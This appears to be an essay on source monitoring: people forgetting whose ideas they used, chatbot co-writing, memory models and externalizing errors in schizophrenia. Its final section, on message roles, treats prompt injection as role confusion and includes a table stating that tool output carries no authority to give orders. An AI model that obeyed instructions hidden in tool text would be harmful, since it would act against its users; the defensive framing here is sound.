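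The instructions asked for the ideas that participants had generated in the first session, but a participant might have forgotten this or read it loosely, and people who add three improvements to an idea arguably have some right to call it theirs. An experiment from 2007 best answers this objection, because participants judged the source of each idea directly. According to a summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, improving ideas still led people to claim them, while imagining them still did not. Elliman gives the rates from that work as 8.8% for improved ideas, 3.3% for imagined ones and 3.1% for ideas that people had only encountered again. Gingerich and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, reviewed two decades of such research and judged source monitoring the most plausible explanation of unconscious plagiarism.

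### Giving ideas away

Brown and Murphy's procedure can show people claiming others' ideas as their own, but not crediting their own ideas to others, because nobody has to recall what the others said. That has made people look more self-serving than they are. Hollins and his colleagues had pairs of students take turns naming members of eight categories. A day later and again after a week, half the students recalled their own answers and half recalled their partner's. Those recalling their partner's answers made about twice as many source errors as those recalling their own.

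This apparent externalizing bias depends on how one counts the errors. Hollins and his colleagues also calculated errors as a share of the answers people recalled from each source. After a week, people misattributed 27% of their own answers and 24% of their partner's. In a follow-up, 19 students sorted everything they remembered into two columns. The figures were 17% and 22%, and the difference was not significant.

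Both counts can be right because people remember more of their own answers. Suppose someone remembers 20 of their own answers and 10 of their partner's, and attributes one in ten of each to the wrong person. The answers they credit to themselves will include 18 of their own and one of their partner's, an error rate of 5%. The answers they credit to their partner will include nine of the partner's and two of their own, an error rate of 18%. The person has no bias in either direction, but has more of their own answers to misattribute.

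Group size can create a similar illusion. Hollins and his colleagues note that in the experiments on improving a university, participants credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas, but each had contributed only a minority of the ideas. Someone who can't remember the source of an idea from a group of four has good reason to guess that it came from one of the other three. The students in pairs did show a real preference, since they credited answers that neither of them had given to their partner more often than to themselves, as in the "it had to be you" effect.

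Whether people mistake someone else's ideas for their own also depends on their partner. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that people were more likely to claim a partner's ideas when the partner was the same sex, and when they recalled the ideas alone rather than with the partner present. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016) also reports more source errors in same-sex pairs. Similar voices could explain the effect of sex. The partner's presence might remind people what the partner had said, or just make them more careful about taking credit for it.

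### Remembering together, and remembering whom one told

People often recall an event together afterwards, which psychologists call collaborative recall. Each person then has both the event and the others' accounts of it to remember. A group usually remembers more than one person would, but less than the same people would if they worked alone and pooled their answers. The usual explanation is that hearing others' recollections disrupts each person's own way of searching memory.

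Collaboration can also spread errors. In 2001 Roediger, Meade and Bergman had each participant look at six household scenes, such as a kitchen, with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The two then took turns recalling objects, and the partner named some that hadn't been there. When participants later recalled the scenes alone, they included more of these objects than people whose partner made no such mistakes. The effect was stronger for objects one would expect in the scene, and when participants had seen the scenes for 15 seconds instead of a minute.

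Roediger and his colleagues named this the social contagion of memory. A participant who recalls the toaster may have forgotten that only the partner mentioned it, which would be a source error. Or the participant may know that it came from the partner and include it because they trust the partner's memory. A recall test doesn't distinguish between the two.

Speakers also have to remember who has already heard a story, which Gopie and MacLeod named destination memory in 2009. They had people tell facts to pictures of famous faces or receive facts from them, and found that people were worse at remembering whom they had told than who had told them. Telling personal facts made destination memory worse, while drawing attention to the listener improved it. Gopie and MacLeod concluded that speakers attend to what they are saying at the expense of the listener. An editor can therefore be sure they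 warned someone about the errors in a draft but be wrong about which colleague it was.

### Ideas and sentences written with a chatbot

People confused their own contributions with a computer's long before chatbots. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had participants take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle. They plagiarised substantially more than participants in Brown and Murphy's earlier study, although the puzzle itself may have caused the difference.

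It is harder to remember who said what after writing with a chatbot, because one party may supply an idea and the other the sentence that expresses it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues studied this in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) with 184 adults in the United States and Britain. For each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, participants produced five short ideas and then a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, so that all four combinations of idea source and sentence source occurred. They had to copy the chatbot's text into the answer box and could change it only by deleting parts.

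About a week later, participants took a surprise memory test in which their 40 sentences were mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows how often they were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
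|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 92% |
| With AI | Own | 38% | 79% |
| Own | With AI | 64% | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% |

The 38% in the second row is below the 50% expected from guessing, so people usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own if they had written the sentence themselves. We would expect this from the experiments on improving ideas, since putting an idea into a full sentence also takes mental work.

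However, these results may reflect a reasonable inference from style as much as a false memory of having had the idea. During the test, participants saw the sentence again but not the original idea, and 58% said they had used writing style to help them decide. Someone who assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea would do well in the first and last rows and badly in the two middle ones, as participants did. Showing the bare ideas at the test would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment also had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether people confuse their ideas with a chatbot's more than with a colleague's.

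The chatbot also affected item memory. Participants recognised about 98% of the sentences when they had done everything themselves, but 88% when they had used the chatbot for both steps. Zindulka and colleagues also cite a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of their own texts. Copying a sentence takes little thought, and people tend to remember what they generate better than what they read.

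Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they were no more confident about the idea's source when right than when wrong. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, only slightly below the 85 they gave when they had come up with both the idea and the sentence. Overall, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

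This is a problem for rules that ask people to declare their use of AI after the fact, because an honest author could confidently give the wrong answer. Zindulka and colleagues give the examples of journals that introduce such a rule after an author has drafted a paper, and courts that ask a lawyer months later which parts of a filing came from AI. A record made during the writing avoids this problem. Some researchers have built tools to keep one, such as HaLLMark, which stores the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions.

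## How can memory for a source be separated from guessing?

Two people who remember sources equally well can score differently on a source test because of guessing bias, the preference for naming one source when memory gives no answer. Suppose two editors each discuss a draft with a colleague, and in each conversation the editor and the colleague make 100 remarks apiece. A week later, both editors recognise all 200 remarks from their own conversation. They remember who made half of each person's remarks and have to guess about the rest. One editor guesses each way equally often, and gets 75 of their own remarks and 75 of the colleague's right. The other says "my colleague" whenever unsure, and gets all 100 of the colleague's remarks right but only 50 of their own. A test that scored only the editors' own remarks would make the second editor seem to have a much worse memory for what they said.

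Scores for language models can be misleading in the same way. When Ranjan and colleagues gave their models feedback, accuracy rose for the models' own words but fell for supplied words. The same pattern would appear if the models had only changed how they guessed.

Averaging the two scores would solve the problem for the editors, because each gets 75% overall. Averaging works less well when people also fail to recognise some items. Researchers then often calculate the share of recognised items that a person assigns to the right source, as in the experiment with imagined voices. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, warn that this score still depends on how well people recognise items and how readily they guess. Someone who calls many forgotten items "old" has to guess a source for each, which lowers the score, while a more cautious person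 calls the same items "new", which excludes them from the calculation.

### A tree of hidden steps

In 1990 William Batchelder and David Riefer proposed a solution in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*. They set out the hidden steps that could lead a person to each answer, gave every step a probability, and estimated the probabilities from how often people gave each answer. Psychologists call this kind of model a multinomial processing tree. The version most used today comes from a 1996 paper by Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder. *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) describes it branch by branch.

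In one kind of test, a person answers "self", "other" or "new" to each item. When shown an item they produced, they recognise it as old with probability D. If they recognise it, they also remember its source with probability d and answer "self". If they recognise the item but don't remember its source, they guess "self" with probability g and "other" with probability 1 − g. If they don't recognise the item, they guess that it is old with probability b and then guess its source; otherwise they answer "new".

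| What happens with one of the person's own items | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises it and remembers the source | Dd | "self" |
| Recognises it, guesses the source | D(1 − d)g | "self" |
| Recognises it, guesses the source | D(1 − d)(1 − g) | "other" |
| Doesn't recognise it, guesses "old" and then a source | (1 − D)bg | "self" |
| Doesn't recognise it, guesses "old" and then a source | (1 − D)b(1 − g) | "other" |
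| Doesn't recognise it, guesses "new" | (1 − D)(1 − b) | "new" |

The chance of each answer is the sum of the branches that end in it:

P("self" | own item) = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

P("other" | own item) = D(1 − d)(1 − g) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

P("new" | own item) = (1 − D)(1 − b)

The tree for the other person's items is the same, except that remembering the source leads to the answer "other". For an item not in the study phase, the participant knows that it is new with probability D, and otherwise guesses with the same b and g.

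In the two-high-threshold model, each act of memory either succeeds or fails completely. An old item has to cross one threshold for the person to recognise it, and a new item has to cross another for the person to know it is new. The thresholds are called "high" because an item never crosses the wrong one, so every false recognition is a guess.

### The same memory with two biases

Let D = 0.7, d = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The chance that a person calls their own item their own is then

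0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × g + 0.3 × 0.4 × g = 0.35 + 0.47g.

The table compares a person who guesses "self" half the time (g = 0.5) with one who guesses "self" a fifth of the time (g = 0.2).

| Item | Answer | g = 0.5 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | "self" | 0.585 | 0.444 |
| Own | "other" | 0.235 | 0.376 |
| Other person's | "self" | 0.235 | 0.094 |
| Other person's | "other" | 0.585 | 0.726 |
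| New | "self" | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| New | "other" | 0.060 | 0.096 |

The person with the bias makes 60% more externalizing errors, although nothing about their memory is different.

A researcher can use the answers alone to calculate what memory contributed to them. Both people call 82% of old items and 12% of new items "old". Guessing adds the same amount to both figures, so the difference between them, 0.70, is D. A person who calls a new item "old" has no source to remember, so the share of these errors that they call "self" is their guessing bias, g. For the biased person, g is 0.024 / 0.120 = 0.2. Guessing also adds the same amount to the "self" answers for the person's own items and for the other person's items, so the difference between those rates is Dd = 0.444 − 0.094 = 0.35. Dividing by D gives d = 0.5.

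The "it had to be you" effect corresponds to a low value of g. By the same reasoning, g was about 0.12 for the students who imagined words in their own voice.

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, found a case where raw accuracy was misleading. They showed 122 students 80 claims about invented brands, each labelled either "Advertisement" or with the name of an independent testing institute. Half the claims under each label were easy to believe and half were not. After about ten minutes of another task, the students saw the 80 claims mixed with 80 new ones and gave a source for each claim they said they had seen before.

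The students correctly attributed advertisements to advertising more often when the claims were hard to believe, because they had mostly forgotten the labels and were guessing that a dubious claim must have come from an advertiser. The model's measure of source memory, d, was only 0.02 for the unbelievable advertisements, compared with 0.32 for the believable ones. The estimate of 0.02 is imprecise, and in a second experiment d was 0.08 for both kinds of advertisement. Neither experiment provided evidence that people remembered the labels on dubious claims better.

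Zindulka and colleagues used a related tree to study writing with a chatbot, with a separate probability for guessing "with AI".

### More unknowns than data

The tree above is simplified. The full version has eight parameters: three values of D (one for each source and one for new items), two values of d (one for each source), two for guesses about the source (a for recognised items and g for unrecognised ones), and b. The data provide nine proportions, one for each of three possible answers to each of three kinds of item. The proportions for each kind of item must add up to one, so only six are free to vary. The model is therefore not identifiable, meaning that many different sets of parameter values would produce exactly the same proportions and the researcher has no way to choose among them.

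The usual remedy is to assume some parameters are equal. Bell and colleagues assumed one value of D for all items and one value for both kinds of source guess, which left five parameters. The worked example also uses one value of d for both sources, which leaves four.

To test the fit, researchers choose the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, and compare the number of answers the model then expects in each category (E) with the number observed (O):

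G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E).

G² is zero if the predicted and observed frequencies match perfectly, and it grows as they diverge. How large it can get by chance depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of free categories minus the number of parameters. With two degrees of freedom, a correct model produces a G² above 5.99 only about 5% of the time. Bell and colleagues used two sets of trees, one for believable and one for unbelievable claims, which gave them 12 free categories and ten parameters, and so two degrees of freedom. Their G² was 2.95, below 5.99, so the fit was acceptable.

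Researchers also use G² to compare parameters. Bell and colleagues refitted the model with the probability of guessing "advertisement" set equal for believable and unbelievable claims. G² rose by 42, more than the 3.84 needed to reject the assumption that the two probabilities were equal.

A model can fit the data well even if its restrictions are wrong. An older version of the model, with one high threshold, assumes that people can never tell that a new item is new and can only guess that it is. This version also fits the answers in the worked example perfectly, but gives D = 0.80, b = 0.12 and d = 0.44. Bell and colleagues cite validation studies that favoured two thresholds, but one threshold better described the data in *Source Memory for Mental Imagery*.

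Using a single g for recognised and unrecognised items is especially doubtful when one of the sources is the person themselves. The "it had to be you" effect might lead people to guess "other" for a word that is only faintly familiar, but to guess "self" more readily for one they clearly recognise. Suppose memory is as in the worked example, and a person guesses "self" for half of the recognised items whose source they have forgotten but for only a fifth of the unrecognised ones. A researcher who assumes a single g, but allows d to differ between the sources, would estimate d at about 0.66 for the person's own words and zero for the other's, although the true value is 0.5 for both. With 100 items of each kind, G² would be only about 0.1, so the model would seem to fit well. In their second experiment, Bell and colleagues added claims without a label, which gave them enough categories to test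 the assumption. It held, but none of the claims came from the participants themselves.

Most participants give too few answers to fit the model to each person separately, so researchers have traditionally added everyone's answers together. Heck and colleagues explain that this is safe only if all participants have the same parameters. If they don't, the estimates can be biased, the margins of error can be too narrow or too wide, and the test may reject a model that is true of every individual. Hierarchical models avoid these problems by giving each participant their own parameters and assuming that these follow a distribution across the group. The estimate for a person with few answers is then based partly on everyone else's answers.

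### What the parameters mean

The order of the branches affects what D and d measure. In the tree above, people first recognise an item and may then remember its source. Cooper and colleagues compared this with a tree in which people first try to recall the whole episode, including the source, and rely on a sense of familiarity if that fails. For a simple test with two sources, the two trees fit the data equally well because one is an algebraic rearrangement of the other.

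The two trees can still lead to different conclusions. In the worked example, the chance of recalling the whole episode is 0.35, and the chance of familiarity when recall fails is about 0.54. If old age halves the chance of recall and leaves familiarity unchanged, only source memory declines in the tree that starts with recall. A researcher using the usual tree would report that ageing damages both kinds of memory, because d falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and D falls from 0.70 to 0.62. Cooper and colleagues fitted both trees to data from young adults, older adults, people with memory problems and people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Their conclusions about these groups depended on the tree, though results from either tree were more consistent than ordinary accuracy scores. They also found that the tree starting with recall fitted better in a test with confidence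 ratings, which can distinguish between the two trees.

Kuhlmann and Symeonidou point out that d can be low either because a person never stored the source or because they stored it but can't retrieve it. They propose adding their 2021 test of stored sources, which shows people features of the original source again, so that a larger tree can estimate storage and retrieval separately.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

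The main objection to these models is that memory doesn't seem to succeed or fail completely, since people can remember a voice more or less clearly. Many psychologists therefore prefer signal-detection models, in which every item falls on a continuous scale from "other" to "self". A person's own items tend to lie nearer the "self" end, but they overlap with items from others. As in the source-monitoring framework, the person's answer depends on which side of a criterion the item falls, and a guessing bias is a shift in that criterion. *Recognition and Source Memory as Multivariate Decision Processes* extends this approach to item and source memory together by placing each item in a space with several dimensions.

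The two kinds of model predict different results as a person's bias changes. In the worked example, the person calls 0.35 + 0.47g of their own items "self" and 0.47g of the other person's. The difference is 0.35 for every value of g, so plotting one proportion against the other gives a straight line. A signal-detection model predicts a curve. Psychologists call this kind of graph a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, and usually obtain its points by asking people how confident they are.

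Yonelinas reported straight lines for source memory in 1999, but Slotnick, Klein and colleagues (2000) found curves in three experiments in *An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory*. Zhou, Osth and colleagues (2021) describe the later debate in *A circular diffusion model of continuous-outcome source memory retrieval*. In 2005 Slotnick and Dodson reanalysed Yonelinas's data and found a curve for the items that people had recognised with high confidence. People were at chance on the source of unrecognised items, and including these items had straightened the line. This seemed to count against threshold models until 2010, when Klauer and Kellen showed that a threshold model can also produce curves if people in the same state of memory don't always choose the same confidence rating.

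Confidence ratings therefore can't show whether the threshold model or the signal detection model is better. In five experiments, Schütz and Bröder (2011, *Signal detection and threshold models of source memory*) manipulated people's biases directly and concluded that the threshold model measured memory and bias at least as well as the signal detection model.

People are also sometimes very sure of the wrong source. *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* presents confident errors about whether an item had appeared on the left or the right as evidence against a threshold, because someone who is only guessing has no reason to feel sure. Such errors count against the simplest threshold model, but Cooper and colleagues' larger trees include a probability of recalling the wrong episode, which would also produce them.

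The best evidence for a threshold comes from tests in which people can be wrong by any amount. In 2013 Harlow and Donaldson paired each word with a point on a circle and later asked people to mark the point for each word. If memory only fades, people should mark points further from the right place as their memories weaken. If it can fail completely, some marks should be scattered evenly around the circle. A mixture of fairly accurate answers and evenly scattered guesses fitted the results better than fading alone. People might have guessed only for words they didn't recognise, so Zhou and colleagues also asked whether they recognised each word. People still guessed for some of the words they recognised. But the answers that weren't guesses varied in accuracy, so source memory may be a matter of degree above the threshold.

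People may differ in this respect, and the answer may depend on what researchers measure. In *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables*, a study of item recognition, only 23 of 47 people were fitted best by the same kind of model regardless of which measures the researchers included.

A researcher who only wants to compare two groups needs to know how much the wrong model could distort the comparison. Suppose memory is continuous, people recognise every item, and their own items lie on average one standard deviation nearer the "self" end than the other person's. With a criterion midway between the two, people call 69% of their own items "self" and 31% of the other's, and a threshold model gives d = 0.38. If the criterion moves 0.84 standard deviations towards the "self" end, the figures fall to 37% and 9%. The model's d then falls to 0.28, so the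 researcher would report worse memory even though only the bias had changed.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the threshold model is true with d = 0.5, and people again recognise every item, the signal-detection measure of memory rises from 1.35 to 1.53 when g falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The researcher would then report better memory, although only guessing had changed.

*Measuring Source Memory* recommends multinomial models as practical tools, while accepting that signal-detection models are probably the better theory. This is reasonable when the groups being compared have similar biases, because both kinds of model will then give much the same result, but it is riskier when the biases differ widely, as they may between people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. A small difference in d between such groups is convincing only if a signal-detection analysis also finds it.

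## Do people with schizophrenia attribute their own words to others?

The symptoms of schizophrenia include hallucinations, which are more often voices than visions. Many psychologists suspect that these voices are a source-monitoring failure, in which a person produces words silently, doesn't recognise them as their own, and experiences them as someone else's. If they're right, people who hear voices should also make more externalizing errors than others, attributing their own words to someone else when researchers test their memory for who said what.

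In the standard test, participants produce some words by answering clues or imagining them, and the experimenter supplies others. Later, the participants say whether each word was their own, the experimenter's or new. Here, an externalizing error means crediting the experimenter with one's own word, and an internalizing error means claiming the experimenter's word as one's own.

*Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991) compared psychiatric patients who hallucinated, patients who had delusions but had never hallucinated, and people with no psychiatric illness. Participants answered easy and difficult clues and listened to pairs of associated words. A week later, the hallucinating patients were more likely than either of the other groups to say that their own answers to difficult clues had come from the experimenter.

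Remembering the effort of finding a word normally helps people identify it as their own. The errors involved the difficult clues, so the hallucinating patients seem to have stored less of this evidence or made less use of it. The comparison with delusional patients also makes it less likely that mental illness in general explains the result. But the experiment was small, and a count of errors can't separate memory from guessing.

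### Combining the patient studies

*Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies* (Brookwell, Bentall and Varese, 2013) combined 15 studies of patients, covering 240 who hallucinated and 249 who did not, with nine studies of people without a diagnosis. Most of those nine compared people who were prone to hallucinations with people who were not. In both sets of studies, people who hallucinated or were prone to it externalized more, and the effects were moderate to large.

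Individual studies often disagree, as expected given how small they are. According to *Measurement practices in hallucinations research*, half of the patient studies that Brookwell and colleagues combined had 30 participants or fewer. If the true difference between two groups is 0.4 standard deviations, a study with 15 people in each group will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

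A larger meta-analysis, *Understanding source monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022), separates externalizing from internalizing errors. It covers 44 studies, with 1,566 patients, most of whom had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, and 1,175 healthy controls. The table shows how many more errors the first group in each row made, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

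| Comparison | Externalizing errors | Internalizing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and healthy controls | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.51) | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.48) |
| Patients with and without hallucinations | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.65) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) |

Patients with schizophrenia as a whole attribute their own words to others more often than healthy people do. They also claim other people's words as their own more often, by almost the same margin. The first row is therefore evidence of general confusion about sources, with little sign that patients favor outside sources.

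The second row fits the theory better, because only externalizing errors clearly distinguish patients who hallucinate from those who don't. Small studies with unwelcome results may have gone unpublished, but correcting for this only lowers the estimate from 0.41 to 0.37. A difference of 0.41 is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen patient who hallucinates will make more externalizing errors than one who doesn't, so the test would be little use for diagnosis.

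It is also less certain that hallucinations are associated with externalizing errors in particular. The two estimates, 0.41 and 0.17, differ by 0.24, and if they were independent, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.08 to 0.57. This is only a rough check, because some of the same patients contributed to both estimates. Still, the fact that only one estimate is significant doesn't establish that the two differ.

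### Forgetting one's own words, or guessing "other"?

A person can score badly on their own words for several reasons. The first row of the next table shows the imaginary participant from the discussion of multinomial models, who recognises 70% of old words, remembers the source of half of those, and otherwise guesses "self" and "other" equally often. Each later row changes one thing.

| What changes | Own word called "self" | Own word called "other" | Own word called "new" | Other's word called "self" |
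|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 23.5% | 18% | 23.5% |
| Recognises only 40% of their own words | 42% | 22% | 36% | 23.5% |
| Remembers the source of only 20% of the own words they recognise | 48% | 34% | 18% | 23.5% |
| Remembers the source of only 20% of all the words they recognise | 48% | 34% | 18% | 34% |
| Guesses "self" only 20% of the time | 44.4% | 37.6% | 18% | 9.4% |

Accuracy for the person's own words drops by similar amounts in all four cases. Only the last is a bias towards the outside source, and only the last leads the person to make *fewer* internalizing errors. Hallucinating patients make, if anything, slightly more of these errors than other patients, so a preference for guessing "other" can't be the whole explanation, although it could be present alongside poorer memory.

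Richard Keefe and his colleagues began fitting multinomial models to patients' answers in 1999 to separate these possibilities. A later study, *Source-monitoring deficits for self-generated stimuli in schizophrenia*, tested 29 patients and 19 controls on words they had generated, seen or heard. The patients were worse than the controls at identifying the source of words they had generated, but about as good with words they had seen or heard. Patients with symptoms such as hearing voices, or feeling that someone had put thoughts into their head, had the most trouble recognising their own words.

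Woodward, Menon and colleagues (2006), in *Optimization of a multinomial model for investigating hallucinations and delusions*, reanalysed published data with a model adapted to questions about symptoms. They compared patients with and without "first-rank symptoms", a traditional list that includes voices commenting on a person's actions and the belief that an outside force controls those actions. Patients with these symptoms were again worse at recognising words they had generated. They were also worse at identifying the source of words they had perceived, and showed an internalizing bias for those words.

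These analyses suggest that the problem is mainly in memory for one's own words. They offer little support for a general preference for guessing "other", and the internalizing bias is in the opposite direction. But dividing 29 patients by symptom leaves very small groups, and the results depend on each model's assumptions about guessing.

Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues (2024), in *The noise in our brain*, found only seven studies suitable for signal-detection analysis. Patients were 0.65 standard deviations worse than controls at telling sources apart, so the deficit doesn't depend on using a multinomial model. The difference in bias was 0.59, which was not statistically significant but is too large to suggest that bias is absent. Seven studies were too few to measure it well.

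### Lower accuracy in a 2026 experiment

In *Is it inside my head?*, Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues (2026) gave a source-memory test to 23 patients with schizophrenia and 24 healthy controls in France. Participants saw 24 words on a screen, and for each one they either heard a man say it through headphones or imagined hearing it. Immediately afterwards, they classified these words and 12 new ones as heard, imagined or new.

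The patients gave fewer correct answers for imagined words than the controls did, but were about as accurate for heard and new words. This does not by itself show that patients mistake their imagination for the outside world. Accuracy was the number of correct answers out of 12, so calling an imagined word "new" lost a point just as calling it "heard" did. A patient who had forgotten more of the imagined words would get the same low score, as in the second row of the table above.

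Fivel and colleagues tested for an externalizing bias by comparing how often patients and controls called imagined words "heard" and heard words "imagined". The balance between the two kinds of error did not differ significantly between the groups, and patients did not make significantly more externalizing errors than controls.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Their patients had milder symptoms than those in some earlier studies, and seven of the 23 had no hallucinations. The small sample is at least as good an explanation. If patients make more externalizing errors than controls by 0.41 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis, a comparison of 23 patients with 24 controls would fail to detect the difference more than two thirds of the time. The result is therefore consistent with either a bias of that size or no bias.

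### Other explanations for the difference

Schizophrenia often impairs memory in general, and a person who remembers less about a word has less evidence of where it came from. Many researchers think that patients also have a specific problem with source memory, but *Distinguishing familiarity based from source based memory performance in patients with schizophrenia* describes the evidence as far from uniform. One argument for a specific problem comes from a review of patient studies. According to *Metacognition* (2022), by the Australian research institute NeuRA, the review found that patients who heard voices were worse than other patients at recognising their own words and actions, but not at recognising new items.

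Damiani and colleagues also argue in the 2022 meta-analysis that more than 60% of the studies matched patients and controls for IQ and still found differences. Their table of participants doesn't support this. It gives comparable IQ scores for 24 studies, and the controls scored higher in all but one. In 11, the gap was ten points or more. Lower general ability could therefore explain part of the difference between patients and healthy people. This is less of a problem when researchers compare patients with other patients, though those groups may differ in how ill they are.

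Medication is also a difference between most patients and controls, as *Testing continuum models of psychosis* points out. In *Source monitoring improvement in patients with schizophrenia receiving antipsychotic medications*, Keefe, Poe and colleagues reported that patients' source monitoring improved on these drugs. If the drugs caused the improvement, they would shrink the gap between patients and controls, so they couldn't explain it. In *Source monitoring and memory confidence in schizophrenia* (2003), patients made more source errors than controls and were more confident in their wrong answers, but those on higher doses showed less of this overconfidence. However, patients on higher doses may differ in other ways, and a drug that helps with one part of the task could still make people slower or less attentive.

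Differences between tasks probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. In the 2022 meta-analysis, patients made more errors than controls, by 0.69 standard deviations for words or actions they had only imagined and 0.38 for ones they had said or carried out. Speaking, unlike imagining, leaves a memory of moving one's mouth and hearing one's voice. The delay before the test also varied, from none in the French experiment to a week in Bentall and colleagues' experiment. The meta-analysis treated new items as coming from outside, so in some studies a patient who wrongly claimed a new word counted as making an internalizing error, although nobody had supplied the word.

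### Is the bias linked to voices or to the diagnosis?

Patients who hallucinate make more externalizing errors than patients with similar diagnoses who don't, which is the best evidence that these errors are linked to hearing voices. But in the 2022 meta-analysis, studies with a higher proportion of hallucinating patients did not find larger deficits overall. Only seven of 19 studies found that patients with more severe symptoms of any kind had worse source monitoring. Comparing whole studies is a weak test because the studies differ in many other ways, and measuring overall accuracy may miss a tendency to make errors in one direction.

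Diagnosis doesn't fully explain the results either. *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* reports a deficit in psychotic forms of both schizophrenia and mood disorders, which suggests that it accompanies psychosis more widely. But the study grouped patients by delusions, so it doesn't show whether the deficit is linked to hearing voices. Damiani and colleagues also cite work that found poor source monitoring in autism and Alzheimer's disease, though people with those conditions may make errors for different reasons.

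Studying hallucination-prone people without a diagnosis could help separate the effects of hallucinations from those of illness and medication, but the results conflict. In *The effects of emotional salience, cognitive effort*, hallucination-prone people tended to attribute their own words to the experimenter, especially when the words were emotional or had taken more effort to produce. This resembles the result with difficult clues. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* found no reduction in source-monitoring ability among healthy people prone to auditory hallucinations.

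The tendency to credit others with one's own words may not be specific to hallucinations. In another non-clinical sample, *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* found that people who more often credited the experimenter with their own words also reported more absorption (becoming lost in what they were doing or imagining) and more gaps in memory, though the correlations were only about 0.25. Someone who often loses track of what they have just done could make this mistake without hearing voices.

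### From a memory test to a voice

Source-memory tests measure how people attribute words they produced minutes or days earlier. A patient who attributes one of their answers to the experimenter a week later may have known it was their own when they gave it. Someone who hears a voice, however, experiences the words as another person's at that moment. Linking these memory errors to hearing voices requires assuming that people judge the source of present experiences much as they judge the source of memories.

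Garrison and colleagues think the two kinds of judgment may overlap, and describe a theory of how people recognise their own actions as they happen. When the brain issues a command to speak, it also makes a copy, known as an efference copy, and uses it to predict how the speech will sound. If the prediction matches the sound, the person experiences the speech as their own. If the copy is missing or the comparison fails, the words seem to come from outside. This would explain why a voice immediately feels foreign, and why people mistake their own words for someone else's rather than the reverse. Garrison and colleagues also report the objection that a silent thought may have no physical consequences to predict, and add that there is no direct evidence of such a comparison in hearing.

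Researchers can test this theory by having people speak while listening to a distorted version of their own voice and asking them whose voice it is. Damiani and colleagues describe two studies in which distortion reduced accuracy most in hallucinating patients, less in other patients and least in healthy people. Tests of whether people recognise their own speech as they hear it most resemble what the theory describes, but they provide the weakest evidence. Brookwell and colleagues found no reliable effect when they pooled these tests, possibly because there were so few.

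Another real-time test asks people to listen to noise and report whether it contains speech. According to *Neurocognitive bases of self-monitoring of inner speech in hallucination prone individuals*, patients who hallucinate are more likely to report sounds that aren't there. Brookwell and colleagues found a robust effect in these tests. These false reports are closer to hallucinations than memory errors are, but they may come from a readiness to hear speech, and they can occur without the person having produced any words and failed to recognise them.

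Judging where a voice comes from may also be separate from judging whose it is. Some patients hear voices inside their head and others hear them outside it. Fivel and colleagues played participants recordings of human vowel sounds, processed to seem as if they came from inside or outside the head. Patients were less accurate than controls with both kinds of sound. They placed 22% of the inside sounds outside, compared with 14% for controls, and 71% of the most realistic outside sounds outside, compared with 92% for controls. Patients' answers were not detectably related to their scores on the memory test, although the sample was small.

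Finally, the voices could cause the memory errors. A person who has heard voices for years has often experienced words in their mind as someone else's, and may reasonably guess "the experimenter" when a word seems familiar but they can't remember producing it. The studies in the 2022 meta-analysis compared people who already had symptoms with people who didn't. To find out which came first, researchers would have to test people's source memory before their first hallucinations, then see who later heard voices.

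## How is a language model told who said what?

People have to infer who said something, but a language model receives that information in writing, through the role markers that the harness inserts before each reply.

The harness usually stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and contents. The table shows what the list might contain if the user in the draft-checking example really did write "leave them as they are". The last column follows the account of roles in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026).

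| Role | Contents | What the role should tell the model |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's instructions for a writing assistant | These rules take priority over the user's wishes |
| User | The request to check the draft and then publish it | A person is asking for something |
| Assistant | A call to the file-reading tool | This is the model's earlier output |
| Tool | The text of the draft | This is information from outside, with no authority to give orders |
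| Reasoning | Notes on which errors to report | This is the model's private working, and it can rely on it |
| Assistant | The list of five errors | This is the model's earlier output |
| User | "Leave them as they are" | A person is asking for something |

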